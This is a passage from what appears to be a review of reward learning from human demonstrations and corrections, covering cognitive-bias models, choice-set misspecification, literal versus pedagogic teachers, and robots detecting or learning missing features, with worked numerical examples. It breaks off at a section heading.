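A wrong human model can harm prediction even when the robot can adjust the reward to fit a person's biased behaviour. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice and so drives over either of two icy patches between traffic cones about equally often. The standard method could add bonus rewards for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor, the share of purely random actions and β. Its best fit was a noisier driver who mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more flexible reward might have fitted better, since the bonus had only two adjustable parts.

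Their own method models the driver as choosing which objects to attend to and then planning as if no others existed. A driver is more likely to attend to an object if doing so improves the plan, but each additional object takes effort, and a personal bias can raise or lower the chance for certain types of object. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered biases about cones and ice well but had more trouble with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving and is hard to infer from it.

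The method also worked with simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, using 12 minutes of driving from each. However, Banerjee and colleagues gave it the drivers' true rewards to infer their biases, while Chan and colleagues had inferred rewards from known biases. A robot that knows neither the rewards nor the biases still needs the kind of extra information that Reddy and colleagues and Shah and colleagues relied on.

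A person may also attend to only some of their preferences while demonstrating. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) simulates people who give a large weight to one subset of features and ignore the rest, and it repeats this for every possible subset. It uses these demonstrations to measure how much each feature varies when people are optimising it and when they are not.

Other recent systems infer what people believe about their surroundings. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that uses occasional sightings of a person to update its estimate of what that person believes about a house. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot that notices a false belief stays silent until the belief causes a problem, for example when someone can't find an apple because it is in the refrigerator. Such estimates could keep a robot from mistaking a search in the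 wrong room for a preference for that room.

A simpler approach is to lower β for choices that are probably biased, without modelling the bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this for language models, using a second model to judge the choices. When three quarters of the simulated choices were biased, a model trained with a separate β for each choice gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, against about 2% with any fixed β. A fixed β can't help because it discounts biased and unbiased choices equally. The method depends on how well the second model recognises bias, though. For the four types of bias that it recognised little better than chance, accuracy improved by at most one percentage point.

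In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) look for systematic patterns in 876 corrections that 120 real people made to a robot's movements. One hypothesis is that a person's opinion of the robot falls steadily until they step in. Another, based on the same research on memorable moments as Chan and colleagues' extremal bias, is that their opinion rises to a peak and then drops. The robot's behaviour before a correction helped forecast when people would step in, and comparing the corrected movement with the original plan was particularly useful for inferring their goal. Using both sources of information worked well for both purposes, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

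## What if the robot misjudges the options a person had or why they chose?

A choice shows what someone prefers only relative to the other options they had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, fuller pack in the same shop. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

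The denominator in the noisy-rational rule sums over the choice set, the options the person is assumed to have had. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes many kinds of feedback as noisy-rational choices from such a set. The robot knows the set when it asks a person to compare two trajectories, but when the person demonstrates a task, it has to guess what else they could have done, and a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this framework, and its formula for demonstrations assumes that the person could have taken any action at every step.

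### Five kinds of wrong choice set

If the person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can at least notice its mistake, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then fall back on some safe behaviour. They sort the remaining errors by how the set of options the person had overlaps with the set the robot assumed, and by whether the best option in either set was open to the person.

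A simple example with invented numbers covers all five classes. Someone steers a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee, and wants to spill as little as possible. The possible motions spill 10%, 50% or 90% of the coffee, and the person always picks the smallest spill available to them. The robot considers two objectives equally likely at first, spilling as little as possible and spilling as much as possible. It assumes β = 1 and a difference of 2 points between neighbouring options. The last two columns give the probability that the robot assigns to the true objective after one demonstration:

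| Class | Person could spill | Robot's assumption | Person spills | With the robot's set | With the true set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10, 50 or 90% | 10 or 50% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| A2 | 10 or 50% | 10, 50 or 90% | 10% | 98% | 88% |
| A3 | 10 or 50% | 10 or 90% | 10% | 98% | 88% |
| B2 | 50 or 90% | 10, 50 or 90% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| B3 | 50 or 90% | 10 or 50% | 50% | 12% | 88% |

In the A classes, the best option was available to the person, while in the B classes it appears only in the set of options the robot assumes they had. Class B1 can't occur, because if the robot's set lies inside the person's, everything in it was available to the person.

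The robot treats the chosen option as probably better than everything else in the set it assumes the person had. In class A2, that set includes a 90% spill that the person never had the chance to reject. The robot is wrong about the options but learns more about the person's preferences than it would with the true set. In class B2, the robot wrongly assumes that the person turned down a 10% spill, and this cancels the evidence from the 90% spill they did turn down. In class B3, only the false comparison is left, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

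### How much regret each class causes

Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes on four 20-by-20 grids, each with lava on some squares and a goal in the corner opposite the start. A trajectory could last up to 35 steps. The robot was given the reward for the goal but had to infer the weight on lava and the reward or cost of each step. The researchers collected all trajectories that were optimal under at least one candidate objective and drew random choice sets from them, six pairs per class on each grid. The simulated person then gave the best demonstration in their own set.

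They measured regret against a robot that knew the true choice set, so a negative value means that the wrong set led to better behaviour:

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because most errors didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its route. The high average for B3 comes from a few very harmful errors. The worst had a regret of 24.7 and, with 24 cases per class, accounts for half of the average. The average is a poor guide to the harm a typical B3 error does, but B3's worst case was still far worse than those in A3 and B2, which had regrets of only 1.2 and 1.6. The small benefit in class A2 could easily be due to chance.

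One of the disasters works like the last row of the coffee example. The person can give only two demonstrations, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set is shorter and crosses less lava, so the robot infers that the person wants to stay on the grid and touch lava as much as possible. If the robot's set also includes the person's other demonstration (error B2), the robot still infers that the person likes long routes, but it correctly infers that they dislike lava.

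The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly because swapping the two choice sets turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its swap. Both conditions often fail in practice, because a person who gains access to a better option will usually take it, and a robot that assumes people can demonstrate anything always errs in the same direction.

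Freedman and colleagues also tested a realistic error. People may consider only demonstrations that end at the goal, because that is what the word "goal" suggests, while the robot treats the goal as one feature among several. In a fifth grid, the robot's set of possible demonstrations included one trajectory that the person's set did not, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The robot interpreted the person's long route through lava as a rejection of that trajectory, and its regret was 0.67.

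### Why a joystick can make people look careless

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study this problem in assistive robots, such as arms mounted on wheelchairs. A joystick has too few directions to control all of an arm's joints at once, so the person has to switch back and forth between movements to keep a cup of coffee upright. An expert may manage this, but someone with little practice, or with a disability that limits hand control, may do their best and still spill most of the coffee. Most methods assume that a person can demonstrate any motion the arm is capable of. A robot using one of them would infer that this person could have moved the cup more smoothly and chose not to.

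Suppose a person can only spill 75% of the coffee or all of it, and spills 75%, but the robot thinks they could also have spilled 50%, 25% or nothing. With β = 1 and 1 point per quarter of a cup, one demonstration makes the robot 88% certain that the person wants to spill coffee. After five identical demonstrations, the odds in favor of that conclusion are about 22,000 to 1. A robot that knew the person's two real options would be 73% certain after one demonstration that the person wants to keep the cup upright, and the odds in favor would be 148 to 1 after five.

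Estimating β doesn't solve this problem. For any β above zero, the robot with the full set infers that spilling is the more likely objective, and with β = 0 it learns nothing. The person chose well both times, taking the better of their two options.

### Building a smaller choice set

People who are teaching rarely demonstrate their worst options, so a robot that waits for them to show everything they can do may miss some of it. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β = 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations.

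Their robot instead generates alternatives that are similar to or simpler than what the person did:

- It adds small random deformations to the demonstrated trajectory, as if the person's hand had slipped.
- It looks for a similar trajectory that needs fewer joystick inputs, by minimising ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁². Here ξ is the demonstration, U is a sequence of inputs, g(U) is the trajectory they produce, and λ sets how strongly the robot favours simplicity over similarity.
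- It looks for a similar trajectory with steadier inputs, by replacing the second term with λ Σ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖², which penalises changes from one input to the next.

The robot performs an ordinary Bayesian update, treating the demonstrations and the alternatives to them as the options the person could have chosen. Someone who corrected the cup less often would have spilled more coffee, so compared with such alternatives, the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

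Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method in four simulations with people of varying rationality, each with a specific limitation. One could see only the lava close by. Two others couldn't change their inputs quickly while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. The last steered three race cars through obstacles but could control only one at a time. The robot with generated alternatives inferred these people's objectives from their imperfect demonstrations. Compared with a robot that knew the true choice set, one that assumed people could demonstrate anything was more confident, and robots with small sets were less confident. These simulations measured the robot's beliefs, not weight error or regret.

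In a user study, ten students used a two-direction joystick to control a real arm with seven joints. Each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks. In the first, they dropped rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle that the arm could pass only by rotating, but the joystick controlled only its position. In the second, they stacked a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, they carried coffee, and moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The robot that compared demonstrations with any possible motion learned to copy the participants' mistakes. Adding only noisy alternatives wasn't enough for the robot to infer what they meant. The full method had the lowest weight error and the lowest regret, which was close to zero, and participants rated it significantly higher in a survey (p < 0.01). The paper shows weight error and regret only in charts,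 so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other studies.

None of the tasks allowed people to demonstrate what they really wanted, so the study tested the method only where its main assumption held. If a skilled person tilts a cup deliberately, for instance to get it under a shelf, sloppier inputs would probably tilt it more, and the robot might then infer that the person had wanted it upright. The participants were students using a difficult interface, so the study provides only indirect evidence that the method helps people with disabilities.

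### Which way to err

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that underestimating the choice set is the safer error if people always choose their best option. If the robot's set is too large, it may contain a better option than the one the person chose. The robot will then rule out the true objective and can become certain of a wrong one. If the set contains only options the person actually had, their choice was the best one in it, so the robot never rules out the true objective. In the worst case, the set contains only the demonstration and the robot learns nothing. As with underestimating β, the robot loses some information but avoids confident mistakes.

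Freedman and colleagues recommend the opposite, a large choice set, because it makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. But a set that contains only some of the person's options always produces an A1 error, which had a mean regret of 0.04 in their tests, compared with 0.23 for B2. Their advice makes sense when the robot doesn't know which options the person had, since leaving some out could remove bad options and keep ones that were impossible for the person. A robot that builds its set from what the person did is less likely to include impossible options, but it still might. For example, a random deformation could hold the cup straighter than the person is able to.

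The two papers also report opposite effects on confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that robots with too small a choice set were overconfident on average, while Jonnavittula and Losey found them underconfident. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a forum post about the first paper, suggests that a choice seems more decisive when the robot knows of fewer alternatives. This can't be true in general, because a choice from a set of one is no evidence. With a finite β and two candidate objectives, leaving out an option strengthens the evidence for the true objective if a person with that objective would pick the option more often than a person with the other one, and weakens it if they would pick it less often, as with the 90% spill in class A1.

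Later methods avoid having to list every option the person had. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) lets a robot imitate actions that the person may have intended but never showed. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) ignores the person's actions and learns only how close each situation is to the goal, which leaves the robot free to find a faster way there. A real robot arm using this method finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that copied the demonstrations. But the method assumes that the interface forced every detour, so in the warehouse it would probably remove the long way round even for a driver who chose it because they prefer roads.

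### People who act and people who teach

A robot can also know a person's options and still misjudge why they chose one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes literal people, who simply pursue their objective, from pedagogic people, who choose actions to teach the robot that objective. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are teaching a literal robot.

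People behave differently when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2016. In one, people moved to one of three goals on a grid, either for their own reward or to show a partner where the reward was. For two of the goals, one approach made the destination clearer. People showing a partner used it in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people acting for their own reward. In another experiment, tiles of some colours took away points and others were safe. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those teaching visited several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them. A standard inference algorithm learned the rewards better from the people who were teaching, even though it assumed that nobody was.

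Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference between literal and pedagogic people with a robot that knows walking on the pavement is allowed and has to infer whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If grass isn't allowed, both use the pavement.

Suppose that the pedagogic person makes the point 95% of the time and that both rules are equally likely at first. When a person uses the pavement, a literal robot gives a 33% probability that grass is allowed, since a literal person might have used the pavement anyway. A pedagogic robot gives it only 5%. The average log loss for the four pairings is:

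| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Literal person | 0.48 | 0.79 |

A robot that ignored the person would have a loss of 0.69. The pedagogic robot does best when it is right to assume that the person is teaching it. When the person is literal instead, its loss is higher than 0.69, because it treats their arbitrary choice of the pavement as a deliberate signal.

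### Why the literal robot is more robust

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds generally. Let U(H,R) be the payoff that a person H and a robot R share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. H₀ is the literal person and R₀ the best possible robot for them. H₁ is the pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person would, and R₁ is the best possible robot for H₁. Then

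U(H₁,R₁) ≥ U(H₁,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₁).

Each step follows from a definition. R₁ is the best robot for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with R₀ can't improve the result. Replacing the pedagogic person with a literal one can't improve it either, because a pedagogic person does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person does. R₀ is the best robot for a literal person, so replacing it with R₁ can't improve the result. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one is therefore never worse than the reverse mistake.

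The proof excludes several situations that matter in practice. It assumes that the person and the robot have the same payoff, which rules out people who don't care whether the robot learns. It also assumes that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects, so it doesn't cover a robot that is right about whether the person is teaching but wrong about β or the choice set. Finally, it assumes that pedagogic people succeed at teaching a literal robot, which excludes people whose well-meant detours confuse it.

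Which robot to build depends on how common each kind of person is, not just on the ranking. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average loss if more than about 70% of people are pedagogic.

### Real teachers and the pedagogic model

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment of Ho and colleagues. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible objectives, and each robot guessed the one it considered most probable. As expected from the proof, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. This was surprising because the pedagogic robot used a model from cognitive science with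 parameters chosen to match these demonstrations.

With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, as expected. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the real teachers had behaved literally. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When they simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot's accuracy was also 90% when each simulated person mixed the two kinds of behaviour in their own proportion.

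This explains only part of the result, since at 90% the pedagogic robot still beat the literal one in simulation. The real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. They also thought they were teaching another person, and may have taught a robot differently.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, studied a teacher that does fit the learner's assumptions. They trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks. The teacher earned an extra reward if it could infer its own goal from its demonstration, which led it to choose less ambiguous demonstrations. The learner earned a similar reward for making its own goals recognisable. This pair learned faster than a standard pair, especially when demonstrations were few. Because both used the same method to infer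 goals, the experiment doesn't test what happens when a teacher departs from the learner's model.

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot's inferences by giving it a more accurate model of people, the mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted the demonstrations much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also use a small example to show that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring objectives.

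In their example, three people have one objective and six have another. Two of the three take action 1 and the other takes action 2. Of the six, two take action 2 and four take action 3. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the frequencies of actions 2 and 3 for the group of six, which makes the observed behaviour four times less probable. But only action 2 is ambiguous, and the three people who take it include two from the larger group. The accurate model considers both objectives equally likely for them, so it gives the correct combination a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. The inaccurate model favours the larger group's objective two to one and gives the correct combination 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 14.8%. (The paper prints a lower value for the inaccurate model, with one factor of 2/3 too many.)

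The inaccurate model does better here only because the robot's prior is also wrong. The robot assumes both objectives are equally common, although twice as many people have the second one. With the correct prior, the accurate model would also reach 14.8%, and no model could do better. A better model of how people act can therefore make the inferred objective worse if it removes an error that offset another.

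## What if the person cares about something the robot cannot represent?

In most of the studies so far, the robot had a feature for everything the person cared about. Even when Carreno-Medrano and colleagues left the true weights off the robot's list, other weights on the same five features could approximate them. If a feature is missing, there may be no weights that describe what the person wants.

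Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and its path crosses a laptop. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from the laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and because nobody pushes perfectly level, the arm also drops a little. A common rule for learning from such a correction is

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)),

where Φ adds up each feature along a trajectory, ξ_R is the trajectory the robot had planned, ξ_H is the trajectory after the push, and α sets the size of the step. The weights here are costs, so a positive weight on height makes the robot stay low. If the push lowers the total height by 0.5 and α = 0.4, the weight on height rises by 0.2. The sideways movement changes nothing, because no feature measures it. The robot now carries the cup lower but still crosses the laptop, so the person pushes again.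 After three such pushes, the weight on height has risen by 0.6 and the laptop is in more danger than before.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a similar case: a person pushes the robot's arm away from her body, and the robot learns to move closer to the table. They point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because a Bayesian robot with a fixed β finds which of its hypotheses fits best without checking whether any of them fits well.

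### β as a measure of confidence

Their solution is for the robot to estimate β separately for each input and to learn little from an input when its β is low. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations, where it is easier to follow.

The robot considers 19 weight vectors, each of length 1, on three features: efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It combines each vector with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. For each of the 171 combinations, the robot works out how probable the demonstration was by comparing it with 1,500 other trajectories, then applies Bayes' rule.

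If some weights explain the demonstration well, the robot assigns most of the probability to those weights paired with a high β. If no weights do, the demonstration is very improbable under any high β, so only low values remain plausible and the robot's beliefs about the weights stay close to its prior. The robot can also stop and ask the person to clarify, or ignore the input, if the most probable β is below a threshold for every weight vector.

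This is the same calculation as the joint estimation of preferences and expertise, except that β now represents the robot's confidence that it can explain the input, instead of the person's skill.

The full calculation is too slow for corrections, which the robot has to interpret while the arm is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore approximate it in five steps:

1. The robot works out how the push changes its trajectory and the features it knows.
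2. It searches for the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It compares the two pushes to estimate β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)). Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest one, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the weight on the person's effort.
4. It converts β̂ into a probability that the person was correcting a known feature. For this it uses data from people whom the researchers had told what to correct.
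5. It multiplies the usual update by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with this probability.

The idea behind the second step is that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push down, so a mostly sideways push probably has another purpose. In the coffee example, suppose that a push has only a sideways and a downward part and that λ = 1. These three pushes lower the cup equally, so the usual rule would learn the same from each:

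| Push | Squared size | Squared size of smallest equivalent push | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 sideways, 1 down | 1.09 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 sideways, 1 down | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 sideways, 1 down | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

The estimate also depends on how hard the person pushes. A gentle push in the same direction as the last one, 0.3 sideways and 0.1 down, gives a β̂ of 11. One such push does little harm because it barely changes the height, but many of them could still teach the robot the wrong thing.

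### Tests on a seven-joint arm

Bobu and colleagues first used simulated demonstrations that were perfect for their objective. When the objective was to keep the cup close to the table, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest β on its list. When the objective was to keep the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, it assigned roughly equal probability to all the weights and favored the lowest values of β, which meant it interpreted the perfect demonstrations as almost random.

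Twelve people then guided a real arm with seven joints from a shelf to a table. The robot knew the same three features throughout:

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights; 10 of 12 demonstrations gave high confidence |
| Stay away from their own body | No | Low β for all weights |
| Same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some cases, low β in others |
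| Stay close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

The third row shows that a high β doesn't prove the robot has the right features. From that starting position, some people's paths avoided both their body and the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. Other people took a path that ignored the laptop. When the robot learned from all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was lower than when people really were avoiding the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow with richer hypothesis sets, in which some wrong objective will usually fit any single demonstration.

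To test corrections, researchers asked 12 more people to push the arm once as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to change the arm's height, its distance from the person or the cup's angle. The researchers then ran the method on these recordings, varying which features the robot knew, so that it could explain a given push in some runs but not in others. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). However, these figures imply that knowing the feature accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β̂ that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. A single push is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

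The method still helped when the robot learned during the task. Another 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret than the usual rule when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), and made no significant difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). Regret means the difference in feature values between the robot's trajectory and the ideal one, without weighting the features by importance. Participants also reported less unintended learning. But a robot that ignores a correction it can't explain only avoids a new mistake, and it will still hold the next cup at the wrong angle.

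### Low skill or a missing feature?

Anyone who interprets β as expertise has the opposite problem. In the warehouse, a skilled driver who keeps clear of a noisy machine that isn't on the map will get a low expertise estimate. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. In their data, both affect β. When the robot had the right feature, the best single demonstration of avoiding the laptop gave a β of 100, but all 12 together gave about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop.

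An example with invented numbers shows why the robot can't separate the two explanations. A person moves a cup across the table 100 times and can always take a short or a long route. The robot knows only that the short route is better by 1 point. On 25 of the trips, a laptop lies on the short route:

| Person | Long routes on the 25 trips with a laptop in the way | Long routes on the other 75 | Estimated β |
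|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, avoids the laptop | 25 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Unskilled, doesn't mind the laptop | about 6 | about 19 | 1.1 |

Both people take the long route on 25 of 100 trips, and the probability the robot assigns to their behaviour depends only on that total.

Sorting the trips by where the laptop was makes them easy to tell apart. If an unskilled person makes 20 trips, five of them with the laptop in the way, and takes the long route five times at random, the chance that these are exactly the five laptop trips is 1 in 15,504. So errors that cluster around one object are strong evidence against random mistakes. But noisy-rational people make more errors where the options are nearly equal, so the comparison has to allow for some clustering. It also has to allow for the number of objects checked, because among hundreds, a few will match the errors by chance.

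Errors that cluster near the laptop can still come from a lack of skill if the arm is hard to steer there. It helps to look at people who steer well elsewhere. If they all make the same detour around the laptop, a missing feature is more likely, unless they share a false belief, such as thinking the arm swings out further than it does. If they take different paths, that is less informative, because the missing feature may matter to only one person.

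Another test is to give the same person a task of similar difficulty whose objective the robot knows and can represent. Ghosal and colleagues used such tasks to calibrate β. If the person's β is 10 on that task but 1 on the original, the robot should suspect that its features leave out something the person cares about, because the person has probably not become clumsier between tasks.

Even agreement among skilled people doesn't always mean that the robot lacks a feature. In the demonstrations of staying close to the table, the robot had a feature for height, but its formula didn't match what people meant by staying close. It added up the cup's height over the whole trajectory, so the best path under the formula dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot interpreted as poor driving.

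Whichever explanation is right, the robot should learn little from an input with a low β. But if the person is unskilled, the robot can then collect more demonstrations or ask for easier feedback, such as comparisons. If a feature is missing, the robot has to learn that feature first.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for a new feature when β falls below a threshold. The person then gives "feature traces". For example, they place the cup above the laptop, then move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions.

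A neural network is then trained to assign each position a value that falls along every trace. It treats each pair of positions on a trace as a noisy comparison, in which the earlier position is more likely to have the higher value. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the study, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces provide 7,410. The network is also trained to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. The robot adds the learned values as a new feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain, which now raises the weight on the right feature.

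An expert taught a seven-joint robot arm in three tasks, each with one missing feature. The resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those from a neural network that learned from complete demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data (p < 0.0001). Twelve people new to the method then taught a simulated arm three features. Their features were much better than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), although all twelve people had a technical background. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) uses the same cycle, but also lets people teach several features before showing the robot how to combine them.

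The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the user study didn't test whether people can name what is missing after a failed correction. It also didn't test whether the robot can tell a missing feature from a clumsy correction. A robot that relies only on a threshold on β will ask a clumsy person to teach it a new feature even when it already has all the relevant ones.

### When the robot has the feature but people neglect it

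A feature can also be missing from the demonstrations while the robot has it. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, even though the distance matters to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models this by giving each feature its own rationality value:

P(ξ|θ,β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(ξ)).

The model predicts the same demonstrations whether a feature doesn't matter to the person (θᵢ = 0) or matters but gets no attention (βᵢ = 0). More generally, only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, so the scaling problem from the first section now arises separately for every feature. Fixing the overall size of the weights no longer solves it, so the robot needs information from outside the demonstrations.

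A language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then compares how much each remaining feature varies with how much it varied for the simulated people described earlier, and picks the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern. It tells the person which features it is unsure about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns the weights, it assumes a high β for the features the person attended to in each set of demonstrations and a low β for the others.

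In simulation, a seven-joint robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more for the features the robot asked about. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned objective ranked highest, relative to the range of true rewards in the test set. With one neglected feature, the method beat robots that asked about random features in all four cases. It also did better with two neglected features, by varying amounts, and it matched or beat random questions after the researchers added four irrelevant objects. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the score was already high before any questions, because trajectories that were good on the other three features also tended to stay close to the table.

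Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways: without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after an explanation that named the neglected feature. They knew from the start that all four features mattered, and the explanation was always correct. The score rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

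The size of this advantage depends more on the assumed β values than on the demonstrations. Only the robot that had given an explanation used a separate β for each feature, since only it had information about what people had been asked to focus on. When the researchers used these separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.18). When they used uniform values for the demonstrations after explanations, the score fell by 0.017 instead of rising. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by providing information the robot could use to interpret what people did.

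The explanation did change people's behaviour. After hearing it, most people reported emphasising the right feature, whereas after watching the robot they often picked the wrong one. But they disagreed about what the explanation meant. Some kept the cup as far from the laptop as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before. The spread between people's average distances from the laptop rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137. A robot that pooled their demonstrations could mistake this disagreement for neglect of the distance to the laptop.

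The method assumes that every relevant feature is already on the robot's list, so the robot can't discover that distance from a laptop is missing. It also assumes that a person either attends to a feature throughout a session or doesn't, and that features vary independently of one another once the robot knows which ones the person attended to. The relevance filter adds another risk, because the robot will never ask about a feature that the language model labels irrelevant, even if this person cares about it.

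### Asking for comparisons instead

More demonstrations may not help much if the person neglected a feature because it was hard to demonstrate. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. Before asking, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and sets the weights of probably irrelevant ones close to zero. Its uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so a standard rule that picks the most informative question will choose trajectories that differ in those features.

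Averaged over 20 simulated combinations of scenes and neglected features, this raised the score by 13.0% after five questions, compared with a robot that started from its original beliefs. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved the learned objective, and they worked best together. Participants also rated answering questions as much less physically demanding than a separate group had rated guiding an arm (3.8 versus 31.7 on the workload questionnaire), but overall workload didn't differ significantly.

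In the study with people, the robot again received the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, where it had to work out the list itself, it sometimes discarded a correct estimate because it wrongly inferred that people had neglected the feature. It then did worse until it had relearned the lost information from the answers.

An explanation can also narrow the person's focus for too long. In the simulations, people who had received one judged the trajectories only by the neglected features, so their answers didn't show how to balance these against the rest. As the robot became surer of the weight on a neglected feature, that weight grew, and the weights on the well-taught features shrank because the whole weight vector could have a length of at most 1. With one neglected feature, the score therefore peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening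 the person's focus as the robot learns, but they don't specify when or by how much.

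## Does a small error in the model of the person mean a small error in the objective?

Most of the damage described so far came from large mistakes, such as taking a novice for an expert or leaving out a feature. But even a designer who avoids these mistakes will never have a model that matches a real person exactly. Refining the model is only worth the effort if it also improves the inferred objective. Hong and colleagues proved that a more accurate model can fail to improve the objective in contrived cases, but improves it on average under certain conditions. Skalse and Abate defined the problem differently and reached much more pessimistic conclusions.

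### A tiny change that misleads the robot

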